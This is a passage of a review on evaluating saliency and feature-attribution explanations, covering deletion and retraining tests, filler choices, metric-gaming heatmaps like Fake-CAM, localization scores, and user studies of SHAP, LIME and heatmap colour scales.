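Researchers have also adapted the curves to models that don't classify photographs. *Saliency-R1* (2026) tests heatmaps for a model that answers in text. It replaces 5%, 15% or 30% of the image and measures how likely the model's original answer still is.

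A deletion curve that starts at a score of 0.60 will usually have a smaller area under it than one that starts at 0.90, even if the heatmap is no better. This problem affects classifiers as well as pedestrian detectors. To avoid it in pedestrian detection, *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) compares two sets of images only within groups of detections that had similar scores before any deletion.

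### How the filler affects the result

A network needs a complete image, so a deletion test has to replace pixels rather than remove them, and the replacements may also affect the model's output. The main objection to deletion is that a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason rather than because the model has lost important evidence.

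*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this second effect can be. When a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph were replaced with the average colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so the first network's accuracy fell largely because the altered images looked unlike the ones it was trained on.

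The choice of filler can also change which heatmap does better on the test. Suppose the scores in the example above came from grey filler and region A is a patch of bright plumage. Blurring A instead would leave its colour almost intact, so the score might fall only to 0.85. The first heatmap's scores could then be 0.90, 0.85, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45, an area of 0.68. The second heatmap's could be 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.45, an area of 0.67, which would make the second heatmap slightly better. If an image generator painted a different bird's plumage over A, the score might fall further than with grey, because the new pixels would be evidence for another species.

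Grey removes both the colour and the detail but adds a strange square. Blur looks more natural but mostly tests whether the model relies on fine detail.

The filler doesn't always change the ranking. Møller and colleagues scored three methods on one network using random noise, zeros and blur as fillers. The best method's score ranged from 0.26 with blur to 0.47 with zeros, but the three methods stayed in the same order. The gaps between their scores were fairly wide, however, and the researchers had trained the winning method with all three fillers.

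### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with the unfamiliar images. They rank the pixels of every training and test image with the heatmap method being tested, then make versions of the dataset with the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels replaced by the average colour. They train new networks from scratch on each version and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. Because these networks were trained on images with the same filler, a drop in accuracy probably means that the replaced pixels held useful information.

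They first checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with all the useless features at the top. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

On photographs, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that make 15 heatmaps from noisy copies of the image did much better. One averages the squared values, and the other measures how much the values vary. SmoothGrad, the original version of this idea, averages the heatmaps without squaring them and did worse than a single heatmap.

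ROAR takes a lot of computation, and Hooker and colleagues had to create 540 altered datasets. It also scores a heatmap of one network by the accuracy of other networks, which may have learned to use different evidence. If an image contains the same information twice, accuracy may not fall until both copies are removed. Hooker and colleagues address this by removing pixels in several stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

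A more serious objection, which *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out, is that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue to the class. If a heatmap marks a bird exactly, the altered image will contain a grey, bird-shaped hole, and the new network may learn to recognize the shape. The heatmap would then get a poor score despite being accurate. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that the accuracy a retrained network can reach depends on how much information about the class is left in the altered images.

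A heatmap's smoothness may also affect the result. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own, more detailed method. When the researchers smoothed their heatmaps, the difference disappeared.

### More realistic fillers

ROAD (remove and debias) avoids retraining by making the removed pixels harder to detect. Rong and colleagues developed it partly because ROAR could rank methods differently depending on whether researchers removed the most or the least important pixels first, as Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) explain in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. ROAD replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. If the neighbours are also missing, the program solves for all of them together. The filled area blends into its surroundings,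 so its outline reveals less about what was removed. However, the filled area is still smooth, and a large one doesn't look much like part of a photograph.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) describes a test that replaces parts of an image with generated content. The test takes the model's second most likely class and uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint it over the 10% to 50% of the image that the heatmap ranks as most important. If the heatmap marked the evidence for the original answer, the model should switch to the second class. A switch to any other class counts as a failure, which rules out many of the odd answers that grey or blurred patches can cause. The test also compares heatmaps from before and after the change, and gives less credit for a switch that doesn't seem to come from the new content.

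Cohen and colleagues compared their test with older ones by measuring how well each separated real heatmaps from random ones. On a network called VGG, their test gave an average gap of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for blurring, 0.18 for deletion and 0.10 for the average colour. On a vision transformer, their test did about as well as blurring and the average colour.

The new test also ranked the methods differently, favouring Grad-CAM or FullGrad, whereas the older tests put SmoothGrad first on all the convolutional networks. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad benefited from its scattered heatmaps, which spread damage across the whole image and confuse the model. This is plausible, but the new test could have the opposite bias. Stable Diffusion has trouble filling isolated pixels, so the program works with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which may suit compact heatmaps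 better. The test also works only for classes that the generator can draw, which was 661 of the 1,000 for two of the networks.

Cohen and colleagues then showed 22 people pairs of heatmaps on which their test disagreed with an older one. The participants overwhelmingly preferred the heatmap that the new test ranked higher. Such preferences can show only plausibility, though the researchers take them as evidence of faithfulness too. The preferences also don't show whether higher-scoring heatmaps help people understand a model better.

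### A breast MRI case study

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much these choices matter for a medical model. Their vision transformer classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They used seven methods to make heatmaps for 116 test scans, then deleted the highlighted patches in steps of 5%.

They used four ways of removing a patch. Three replaced it with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The black and white values were far outside the range of the real scans. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer leave the patch out of its calculations, so it needs no filler. This is possible because a transformer handles an image as a set of separate patches. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for four of the methods and for a random order.

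| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the heatmaps scored about the same as a random order, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse. With attention masking, every method in the table scored clearly better than random. A researcher who had used only black patches might have concluded that none of the heatmaps was much use.

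As Poolpol and colleagues emphasize, the ranking depends on how they removed the patches. Still, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout came first and second (or tied) every time, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. The filler had a much larger effect on whether the test could detect a good heatmap.

They found another problem with comparing different kinds of heatmap. Grad-CAM makes a heatmap for one class, while some methods for transformers show where the model's attention goes regardless of class. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over the three classes. Its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 for a simple attention map. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage had come from its heatmaps being specific to one class. Elisha and colleagues' contrastive scores also depend on the distinction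 between heatmaps that are specific to a class and those that are not.

The study covers one dataset and one model, which was right only 57% of the time. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a heatmap should be faithful to a weak model as well as a strong one. Still, the methods could rank differently with a better classifier.

### Scoring well without explaining anything

A useless heatmap can do well on some tests. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with Fake-CAM, a heatmap that marks every pixel as important except the one in the top-left corner.

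Fake-CAM was aimed at two popular measures, average drop and average increase. Both compare the model's class score for the full image with its score when it sees only the highlighted part. Average drop is the mean percentage fall in the score, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.72 counts as 20%. Average increase is the percentage of images for which the score rises. Fake-CAM hides a single pixel, so the score hardly changes, and for almost half the images it rises slightly.

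The table compares Fake-CAM with Score-CAM, a genuine method that did well in the same experiment. The results are for VGG on 50,000 photographs.

| Measure | Better if | Fake-CAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | Lower | 0.15 | 26.13 |
| Average increase | Higher | 45.51 | 24.75 |
| Deletion | Lower | 32.87 | 9.52 |
| Insertion | Higher | 35.70 | 47.00 |
| ADCC | Higher | 0.01 | 81.66 |

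Deletion and insertion both detected Fake-CAM, because they depend on how a heatmap ranks the pixels and Fake-CAM ranks nearly all of them equally. Poppi and colleagues' solution is ADCC, which combines average drop with two other measures: how small the highlighted area is, and whether the heatmap stays the same when the method runs again on the highlighted part alone. The combined score is close to zero if any of the three is very bad, and Fake-CAM fails because its highlighted area is too large. But some faithful heatmaps should be large. For the model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the evidence covers the whole picture, so ADCC would give an accurate heatmap a low score.

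Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues no longer report average drop or average increase, citing a 2024 critique by Zhang and colleagues, who proposed a corrected version.

A method can also do well on a test because its developers trained it to maximize the score. Møller and colleagues did this openly with Ra-NEM, a second network that learns to produce heatmaps with the best possible insertion and deletion curves. Ra-NEM had the highest average score across four image classifiers, 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, an older method that hides random parts of the image. The result shows that the training worked, but it can't establish that the curves measure faithfulness.

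The other results are therefore more informative. Ra-NEM's heatmaps changed almost completely when the researchers scrambled the model's weights, with a correlation of only 0.05. But it came fifth on one of the four classifiers, and Møller and colleagues report that it sometimes highlights the wrong area. Unlike most of its competitors, it predicts a heatmap without testing changes to the image being explained.

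### Why the tests disagree

Mumuni and Mumuni compared published rankings of explanation methods and found that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion often disagree. Even a single measure's ranking can change with the model, the dataset or the stage of training. There are some regularities, such as integrated gradients often scoring poorly and Score-CAM often doing well. But a paper that reports one test on one model gives little reason to prefer the winning method elsewhere.

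Some disagreement between the tests is reasonable because they measure different things. For example, a heatmap might mark only one of two similar dogs in a photograph. Deleting that dog barely affects the score for "dog", since the other is still there, so the heatmap does badly on deletion. Restoring the same dog to an empty image raises the score at once, so the heatmap does well on insertion. Both results are correct, because the marked dog is enough for the model's answer but not necessary for it.

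Researchers can also delete the least important pixels first, which tests whether the pixels the heatmap ranks lowest are in fact unimportant to the model. *Learn to Rank* (2026) deletes pixels in both orders, tracks the model's accuracy, and reports the results alongside those for insertion and deletion.

Other disagreements probably come from the fillers. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues developed a heatmap that combines a coarse and a fine layer of the network. On brain scans, its deletion area was 0.51, worse than the 0.45 for a version with only the coarse layer, but the two had almost the same insertion score. On ordinary photographs, their deletion areas were nearly equal too. The researchers attribute the larger gap on brain scans to filler that looks especially unnatural there. They may be right, but this is a convenient explanation for a poor result from their own method, and they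 didn't test it with a more realistic filler.

### Comparing the heatmap with a known location

Localization tests check whether the heatmap matches a box or outline that someone has drawn around the object in an image. They don't change the image or the model.

- The *pointing game* counts a hit if the heatmap's highest value is inside the outline.
- *Intersection over union* first turns the heatmap into a plain shape, for example by keeping everything above half the highest value. It then divides the area shared by the shape and the outline by the total area they cover together.
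- The *energy-based pointing game* measures how much of the heatmap's total value is inside the outline.

The size of the object strongly affects the results. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' experiments, Grad-CAM hit the target in 89% of everyday photographs but only 20% of brain scans. The objects filled 44% of the photographs on average, while the tumours filled about 3% of the scans. Tumours of the pituitary gland were smaller than one cell of the 8 × 8 grid behind Grad-CAM's heatmap, and it hit only 1.3% of them. To allow for size, the researchers divide the share of the heatmap's value inside the object's outline by the share of the image that the object covers. A heatmap with 12% of its value inside a tumour that covers 4% of the scan would score 3, and a uniform heatmap would score 1.

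Intersection over union has a different bias. On the photographs, it favoured spread-out heatmaps because they covered more of the large boxes. Grad-CAM++ scored 43% and the researchers' method 26%, even though their method did better in the pointing game, with 95% to Grad-CAM++'s 88%.

A more basic objection is that the outline shows where the object is but not what the model used. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes that a faithful heatmap can reveal an unwanted shortcut. If a model recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap will mark the water and fail the test.

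Something like this may have happened with the brain scans. Two types of tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, were similar in size, but the heatmaps scored 1.73 on the size-adjusted measure for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and make it swell. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the model used the swelling, which is outside the outline, but they did not check this by altering the swollen tissue.

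The opposite error is also possible. On brain scans, LayerCAM had the best pointing-game score of the older methods (31%), but its heatmaps barely changed when the researchers scrambled the classifying layer. The heatmaps located tumours largely from the structure of the image and depended little on how the model used them.

Localization scores are more useful when researchers know what the model relies on, and synthetic images can help them find out. FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds that Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, lets a program remove the beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail and record how the model's output changes. The change shows how much that part matters to the model, and the program can redraw the bird without leaving a grey patch. *ConEx* (2026) uses 500 of these images to check whether heatmaps cover all the important parts, leave out the unimportant ones, and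 distinguish between classes. The birds are much simpler than real photographs, so a method that correctly picks out a beak from five possible parts may still fail on a scan where the evidence is a faint change in texture with no clear boundary.

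## Experiments on charts of feature importance

Faithful scores are of little use if people misread the chart that shows them. Researchers can test the chart by drawing the same scores in different ways and asking people questions with correct answers. Such experiments are rare because, as Collaris and colleagues note, these charts usually appear alongside a new explanation method and are seldom studied on their own. Some experiments also change the explanation's content, which makes it harder to tell whether the drawing caused a difference.

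### Bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots

Collaris and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of the three standard charts. They trained a model on 1970s Boston housing data and used SHAP to explain its predicted prices for two houses. The model had 12 features, including the crime rate, the number of rooms and the tax rate. The 267 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw two of the three charts, one for each house.

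Participants answered nine multiple-choice questions about each chart:

- Two were about importance, such as which feature contributed most to the price.
- Four were about direction, such as whether a feature had raised or lowered the price.
- Three were about additivity, such as the combined effect of two features.

The researchers expected the more elaborate charts to do better. Waterfall and force plots should have had an advantage on the additivity questions, because readers of a bar chart have to add up the contributions themselves.

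The table gives a typical participant's chance of answering correctly, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' regression model and averaged over chart orders.

| Chart | Importance | Direction | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

Bar charts and waterfall plots did about equally well. Force plots lowered the overall share of correct answers by about six percentage points. People also took longer to answer the importance questions with them and rated them as less informative.

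The order of the charts affected the results. Participants did worse with force plots when they saw them first, but not when they saw them second, perhaps because they had already learned what to look for from a bar chart or waterfall plot. They did slightly better with waterfall plots than with bar charts on direction and additivity, but only on the second chart they saw. Waterfall plots may therefore have a small advantage once people have had some practice. The researchers chose their sample size to detect medium-sized differences, so the experiment can't show whether this small advantage is real.

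They tentatively recommend bar charts because they found no clear benefit from the extra complexity of a waterfall plot. This advice is sensible for people who will see one chart once, but less certain for analysts who read such charts every day.

Participants scored especially low on two questions. One asked for the smallest set of features that would put the price above a certain amount, and 52% of participants would have been right if any set that did this had counted as correct. The other asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. SHAP values can't show this, but 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall. Leaving out both questions did not change the main findings.

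### Redesigned charts and readers' skills

Force plots might have done badly because of details that are easy to fix, such as showing increases on the left. Collaris and colleagues moved the increases to the right, reversed the waterfall plot so that it read from top to bottom, and repeated the experiment with 279 new participants.

The changes made little difference. Participants did slightly worse on the importance questions than those in the original experiment. The gap between force plots and the other charts seemed to narrow, but the evidence for this was weak. The evidence against force plots therefore comes mostly from the default design, although most people will see that design. Which part of the design causes trouble is also unclear. The other two charts give each feature its own row, so the problem may be the force plot's single line more than the idea of features pushing the price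 up or down.

The researchers had expected experienced readers to benefit more from complex charts. Before the quiz, participants answered questions about their familiarity with charts, "cognitive skills" and knowledge of AI. None of these had much effect. Across both experiments, people who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but got slightly fewer answers right.

The researchers conclude that their recommendations apply whatever a reader's skills, which goes further than the evidence. The questions about cognitive skills asked whether people enjoy thinking and prefer complex problems, which doesn't measure how good they are at either. Participants also rated their own familiarity with charts, and all of them had a degree. A test of chart reading and a broader sample might have shown larger differences between readers.

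### Six ways of explaining a loan decision

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of designs. The researchers collected 26 visualizations from 20 tools that explain individual predictions from tabular data. They coded each on 27 yes-or-no dimensions, such as whether colour showed the direction of a feature's effect, whether the chart printed the size of the effect as a number, and whether it included a base value. They then chose six visualizations that covered most of these characteristics.

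Two of the six were SHAP's waterfall and force plots. The other four were:

- **LIME's display**, which has a bar chart of contributions, a second bar chart with the probability of each outcome, and a table of the applicant's details.
- **ELI5**, a table of contributions with rows shaded from green (positive) to red (negative).
- **Ceteris-paribus (CP) profiles**, a set of small graphs that show how the output would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.
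- **Anchors**, an if-then rule listing conditions under which the model almost always gives the same answer, with some examples.

The experiments had 818 participants, also from Prolific, and most knew little about machine learning. Of these, 438 saw one of the six original visualizations. The others took part in follow-up experiments with altered versions.

Participants judged a model that recommended whether to give people loans, based on their age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. The model was strongly biased against women, approving 24% of the men and 1.4% of the women in one set of test cases. Each participant saw seven scenarios, including one that compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different decisions.

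After each scenario, participants said whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed the model towards yes or no. The comprehension score is the total number of correct answers. Participants also answered questions about whether the model was fair and used the right features, and rated its accuracy and how willing they would be to rely on it. The table gives the average total scores.

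| Visualization | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| CP profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The researchers used the same contribution values and feature order in every visualization, so LIME's top score reflects its display, not its method of calculating contributions. The four visualizations that show contributions directly had fairly close scores, with the waterfall plot only one point ahead of the force plot. Collaris and colleagues also found small differences.

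CP profiles and Anchors did much worse, but the questions put them at a disadvantage. Readers had to work out a feature's importance from the shape of its CP graph, although Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that these graphs were not designed to show importance. CP graphs show what happens to the output when a feature changes, which 91% of participants in the house-price experiment wrongly tried to learn from SHAP values. A question about this would probably have favoured CP profiles. The low scores are a reason not to use CP profiles for ranking features, but they don't show that bar charts explain a model better in general.

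Participants also said which parts of the visualizations helped them most and least in understanding the model. Colour was the most popular, with 186 people calling it helpful and 31 calling it unhelpful. More people called the base value unhelpful (52) than helpful (16). This may be one reason why waterfall and force plots gained so little from their extra information.

People's ratings of their own understanding were only a rough guide to their scores, with a correlation of 0.33.

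### Why better comprehension lowered trust

People who understood the loan model better tended to trust it less, though the correlation was modest (−0.28). This runs against the common hope that explanations will make people trust AI more. Kaufman and colleagues suspected that people who understood the model were more likely to notice its bias, which lowered their trust.

They tested the idea with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. An extra ten points of comprehension went with 2.7 more points of perceived bias. Each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, so the route through bias accounts for a fall of about 6.3 points:

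2.7 × −2.35 ≈ −6.3

Among people who perceived the same amount of bias, comprehension had no detectable link with trust. Understanding the model seemed to lower trust only when it led people to see the model as unfair.

This analysis can't establish cause and effect by itself. People who already distrusted the model may have been quicker to call it unfair. The questions also overlap, since someone who thinks a model uses the wrong features will probably doubt its accuracy too. The researchers therefore ran three follow-up experiments in which they changed the visualization or the model.

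In the *explicitness* experiment, the researchers added numbers to the CP profiles that appeared when participants moved the mouse over a graph. The numbers gave the size and direction of each feature's effect.

The fairness experiment used a new display built from elements that had done well, such as LIME's probability bars. One group used it to examine the original model, and another used it to examine a model trained to approve similar shares of men and women, and of older and younger people.

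In the *bias-perception* experiment, both groups saw the same biased model. One version of the new display showed CP graphs on mouse-over, and the other was simpler and had no axes.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. An effect of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
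| Numbers added to the CP profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fairer model instead of the biased one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| CP graphs added, compared with the simpler display | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

Adding the numbers improved comprehension and lowered trust, as predicted. However, the researchers reused their earlier results for the ordinary CP profiles, so the two groups took separate surveys and may have differed in other ways. In the fairness experiment, people trusted the model more when it was fairer, which supports the other half of the explanation. Some still considered the fairer model discriminatory, apparently because its features included sex and age.

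The bias-perception experiment is the most worrying for anyone who relies on these displays to detect unfairness. The display with more graphs made the same biased model seem fairer and more trustworthy, while comprehension hardly changed. This shows that a designer could hide a model's bias, deliberately or by accident, without giving false information. The two displays differed in several ways, so the experiment can't establish whether the extra graphs, the axes or the general clutter caused the effect.

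Trust ratings are a poor measure of a chart's quality unless researchers know how much trust the model deserves. In the comparison of six visualizations, the CP profiles received the highest trust ratings, but the model approved very few women, so lower trust would have been more appropriate.

The effects of design were also much smaller than the differences linked to people's own prospects. Participants who thought the model would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them, trusted it more by 1.26 standard deviations, although the researchers did not control what people expected. The bias was also a familiar kind, and seeing "sex" on a list of five features may alert people to possible discrimination. They might miss a subtler bias in a chart with 50 features.

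### Charts compared with written lists

Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, compared charts of feature attributions with bulleted lists that contained the same information. The study had 280 participants and used two models, one predicting the risk of obesity and the other a defendant's risk of reoffending.

Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation: feature attributions from LIME, an if-then rule, or a counterfactual, which states what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Each kind came as a chart or as text, and control groups saw only the model's prediction. Each group had 20 people per model.

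Participants made their own prediction for each of four cases. They then saw the model's prediction and the explanation, chose the features they thought had most influenced the model's prediction, and could change their own prediction. Delaunay compared the chosen features with those in the explanation. Precision is the share of the chosen features that were in the explanation, and recall is the share of the explanation's features that the participant chose. If an explanation contains three features and a participant chooses two, only one of which is in the explanation, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/3.

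In the obesity task, people who read attributions or rules as text had higher recall than those who saw charts. The reverse was true for counterfactuals. The format had no significant effect on precision in either task, or on recall in the reoffending task.

The kind of explanation made a bigger difference. Typical precision in the obesity task was about 0.9 for rules and above 0.5 for attributions, but only about 0.3 for counterfactuals, no better than in the control group. Delaunay concludes that rules give people the best understanding, but the scoring makes this comparison unreliable. A counterfactual may name only two features even if the model uses ten, and a participant who chooses one of the other eight is marked wrong. Participants are also more likely to pick the right features by chance when the explanation names more of them.

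Comparing a chart with a list of the same features avoids this problem. But the charts of rules and counterfactuals were unfamiliar, because these explanations normally appear as text. The result for attributions is more relevant to everyday use, and it suggests that a short list can sometimes work at least as well as a chart.

Delaunay also reports that charts increased trust, based on the obesity task, where people who saw charts became more confident in their own predictions after seeing the model's. This measures trust only indirectly, and a questionnaire about trust in the AI showed no difference. It was also the only significant result among 18 tests of the overall effect of format. At the usual significance threshold, 18 tests would produce about one false positive on average even if format had no effect, so the finding needs repeating.

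All the clear effects of format appeared in the obesity task and none in the reoffending task. Readers bring their own beliefs about each subject, and a chart that works well for one subject may not work for another. The other experiments used only house prices or loans, so their results may not apply to other subjects.

Picking features out of an explanation also doesn't show that a person can use it. Delaunay suggests forward simulation as a deeper test. The house-price and loan experiments have the same limitation, because participants answered questions about a chart while looking at it. Most of the charts were also static, whereas analysts can often select a feature or compare several cases.

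### What readers add to a chart

Even people who read a chart correctly may draw conclusions that it doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues studied this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw explanations of models that predicted a person's risk of disease from seven measurements, such as glucose level and body mass index.

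Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a decision surface, which is a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary
- a written counterfactual
- the model itself, either as a decision tree or as an equation with a table of its weights

The models were simple enough that the researchers could guarantee the explanations were faithful, so any misunderstanding came from the reader or the presentation, not from inaccurate scores.

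For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One could be judged true or false from the explanation. The other was relevant but went beyond the explanation, so the right answer was "cannot infer". For the bar chart, the first was a statement such as "Glucose is the most important factor", and the second was that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase their predicted risk. Participants could not infer the second because the bars showed only how much each feature mattered, not whether higher values raised or lowered the risk.

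Participants were right about the information in the bar chart 68% of the time, compared with 85% for the decision surface, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. They did much worse on statements that went beyond the explanation, where the best result was 39%, for the counterfactual. The researchers' regression implies that only about 20% recognized that the bar chart couldn't settle the statement about BMI and insulin. Choosing among the three answers at random would have given 33%, so most people were not just guessing. They probably relied on what they already believed about BMI and health.

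People made a similar mistake with SHAP values in the house-price experiment, where Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants used common sense about crime and house prices. In both cases, the subject is familiar, so people can easily mistake their own knowledge for something the chart shows.

People who wrongly drew a conclusion from the bar chart were also more confident than those who recognized its limits. Participants rated the bar chart and decision surface easiest to understand, but also over-interpreted them most. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are more misleading. That may be true, but they tested only four kinds of explanation, with different statements for each. The statement about BMI may have been unusually tempting because it sounds medically correct. Many participants may also have expected every question to have a definite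 answer. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight questions, although it was correct for four.

People with more education did better on both kinds of statement. Collaris and colleagues could not have detected much of this effect because all their participants had degrees. People who scored higher on a short graph-reading test did slightly worse on statements about information in the explanations, and no better on statements that went beyond it.

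Xuan and colleagues point out that a caption could warn readers about some of what a chart leaves out, but could not list everything. They suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps. For example, people often assumed that the two features in a decision surface were the most important ones, and a bar chart beside it could correct this. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) develops the idea into a framework for choosing pairs that clear up likely misunderstandings without repeating each other.

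However, adding a second explanation can have unwanted effects. When Kaufman and colleagues added CP graphs to their display, which supply the kind of information that a chart of contributions lacks, people became less likely to see that the loan model was biased. Designers would therefore need to test the two explanations together and ask people about the model's faults as well as the charts.

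## Experiments on colour, overlay and highlighting in heatmaps

Readers can check the length of a bar against a bar chart's axis, but in a heatmap they have to judge amounts from colour, often with a photograph or a sentence showing through. The designer has to choose the colours, how much of the input to leave visible, and the lowest score to show.

Heatmap scores that can be positive or negative need a diverging scale, with a neutral colour in the middle. If scores are never negative, a sequential scale, which runs in one direction from low to high, is enough. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, chooses between the two automatically and puts the neutral colour at zero. It can also draw the scores as contour lines, so that the map can show another layer, such as temperature, in colour.

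Designers often lay a semi-transparent "jet" scale, from blue through green to red, over a photograph. According to *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), these colours interfere with those of the photograph, and the unimportant regions stay visible and can attract attention. The researchers therefore made a second version that blurs the photograph where the scores are low. This keeps the original colours but makes it harder to see what the model ignored.

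### Masks, contours and heatmaps

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) compared three ways of drawing the same Grad-CAM scores. The mask shows only the parts of the photograph where the score is above a cut-off. The contour version has five lines, each joining points with the same score, like height lines on a map. The heatmap colours every point, from dark red for low scores to bright yellow for high ones.

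Participants judged whether a visualization matched an object in the photograph. They had to consider whether the highlighted area covered most of the object, stayed mostly inside it, and included its most characteristic parts. Each of the 90 participants saw only one kind of visualization and completed 60 trials. Each trial showed nine versions of the visualization with different settings, such as a higher or lower cut-off, and participants selected every version they thought matched.

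The researchers chose cases without an obvious answer. In a third of the trials, the highlighted area covered most of the object but spread far beyond it. In another third, it was mostly inside the object but covered only a small part of it. The rest were in between.

People accepted more versions as the overlap with the object increased, and the size of the increase depended on the type of drawing. According to the researchers' regression, raising the overlap (measured as intersection over union) from 0.2 to 0.4 adds about 1.7 accepted versions out of nine for contours, 1.6 for heatmaps and 0.9 for masks. The type of drawing made little difference when the overlap was poor.

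Zhao and colleagues think that contours and heatmaps let people discount areas with low scores, whereas a mask makes everything above the cut-off look equally important. One participant accepted six heatmap versions of an explanation for a polar bear. Another, who saw the same scores as masks, accepted three, apparently because the masks split the bear's body in two. The comparison between contours and masks is more convincing than the one between heatmaps and masks, because contours and masks both varied a single cut-off over the same range. The heatmaps varied the lowest and highest scores on the colour scale, so the nine pictures may simply have looked more alike.

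People were also more forgiving of a highlighted area that was too large than of one that was too small. They accepted an average of 3.6 versions when the area spread beyond the object and 2.4 when it covered only part of the object. With oversized areas, they accepted an average of 4.2 contour versions and 3.9 heatmaps, but only 2.6 masks.

More acceptance isn't necessarily better, because the task has no right answer. A developer looking for shortcuts needs to notice when a model also relies on the background. A drawing that makes people lenient about oversized areas could hide this. Masks might be better for this purpose, though the experiment didn't test that.

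Participants also preferred higher cut-offs when the highlighted area was too large, which shrink it to fit the object. Zhao and colleagues built a prototype that predicts which settings viewers will accept, but they stress that it doesn't identify a correct setting. A designer could use the prototype to avoid confusing people needlessly, or to make a model seem more focused on the object than it is.

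### Colour scales and visual impairment

Labarta and colleagues varied the colours of heatmaps but not the type of drawing. They recruited 455 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Of these, 78 reported a visual impairment, including 55 with colour blindness. Each participant saw 16 images with heatmaps from one method (layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM or LIME) in a mix of three colour scales. Two of the scales, BWR and Coolwarm, run from blue to red through a pale middle. The third, Cividis, runs from dark blue to yellow and was designed for people with colour vision deficiencies.

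Participants decided whether the AI's answer was right and rated their confidence, their mental effort and how efficiently they could use the explanation. They were correct 51.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but their average confidence was 73%. If "positive" in the published figures means that the AI was right, they accepted about 70% of its correct answers and 67% of its wrong ones, which would mean the heatmaps barely helped them tell the two apart.

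Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with and without impairments, but the ratings did. The table gives the size of the difference in ratings as a rank-biserial correlation. The correlation is 0 if the groups don't differ, and 1 if everyone without an impairment gave a more favourable rating than everyone with one. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.30 means that in 65% of pairs with one person from each group, the person without an impairment gave the more favourable rating.

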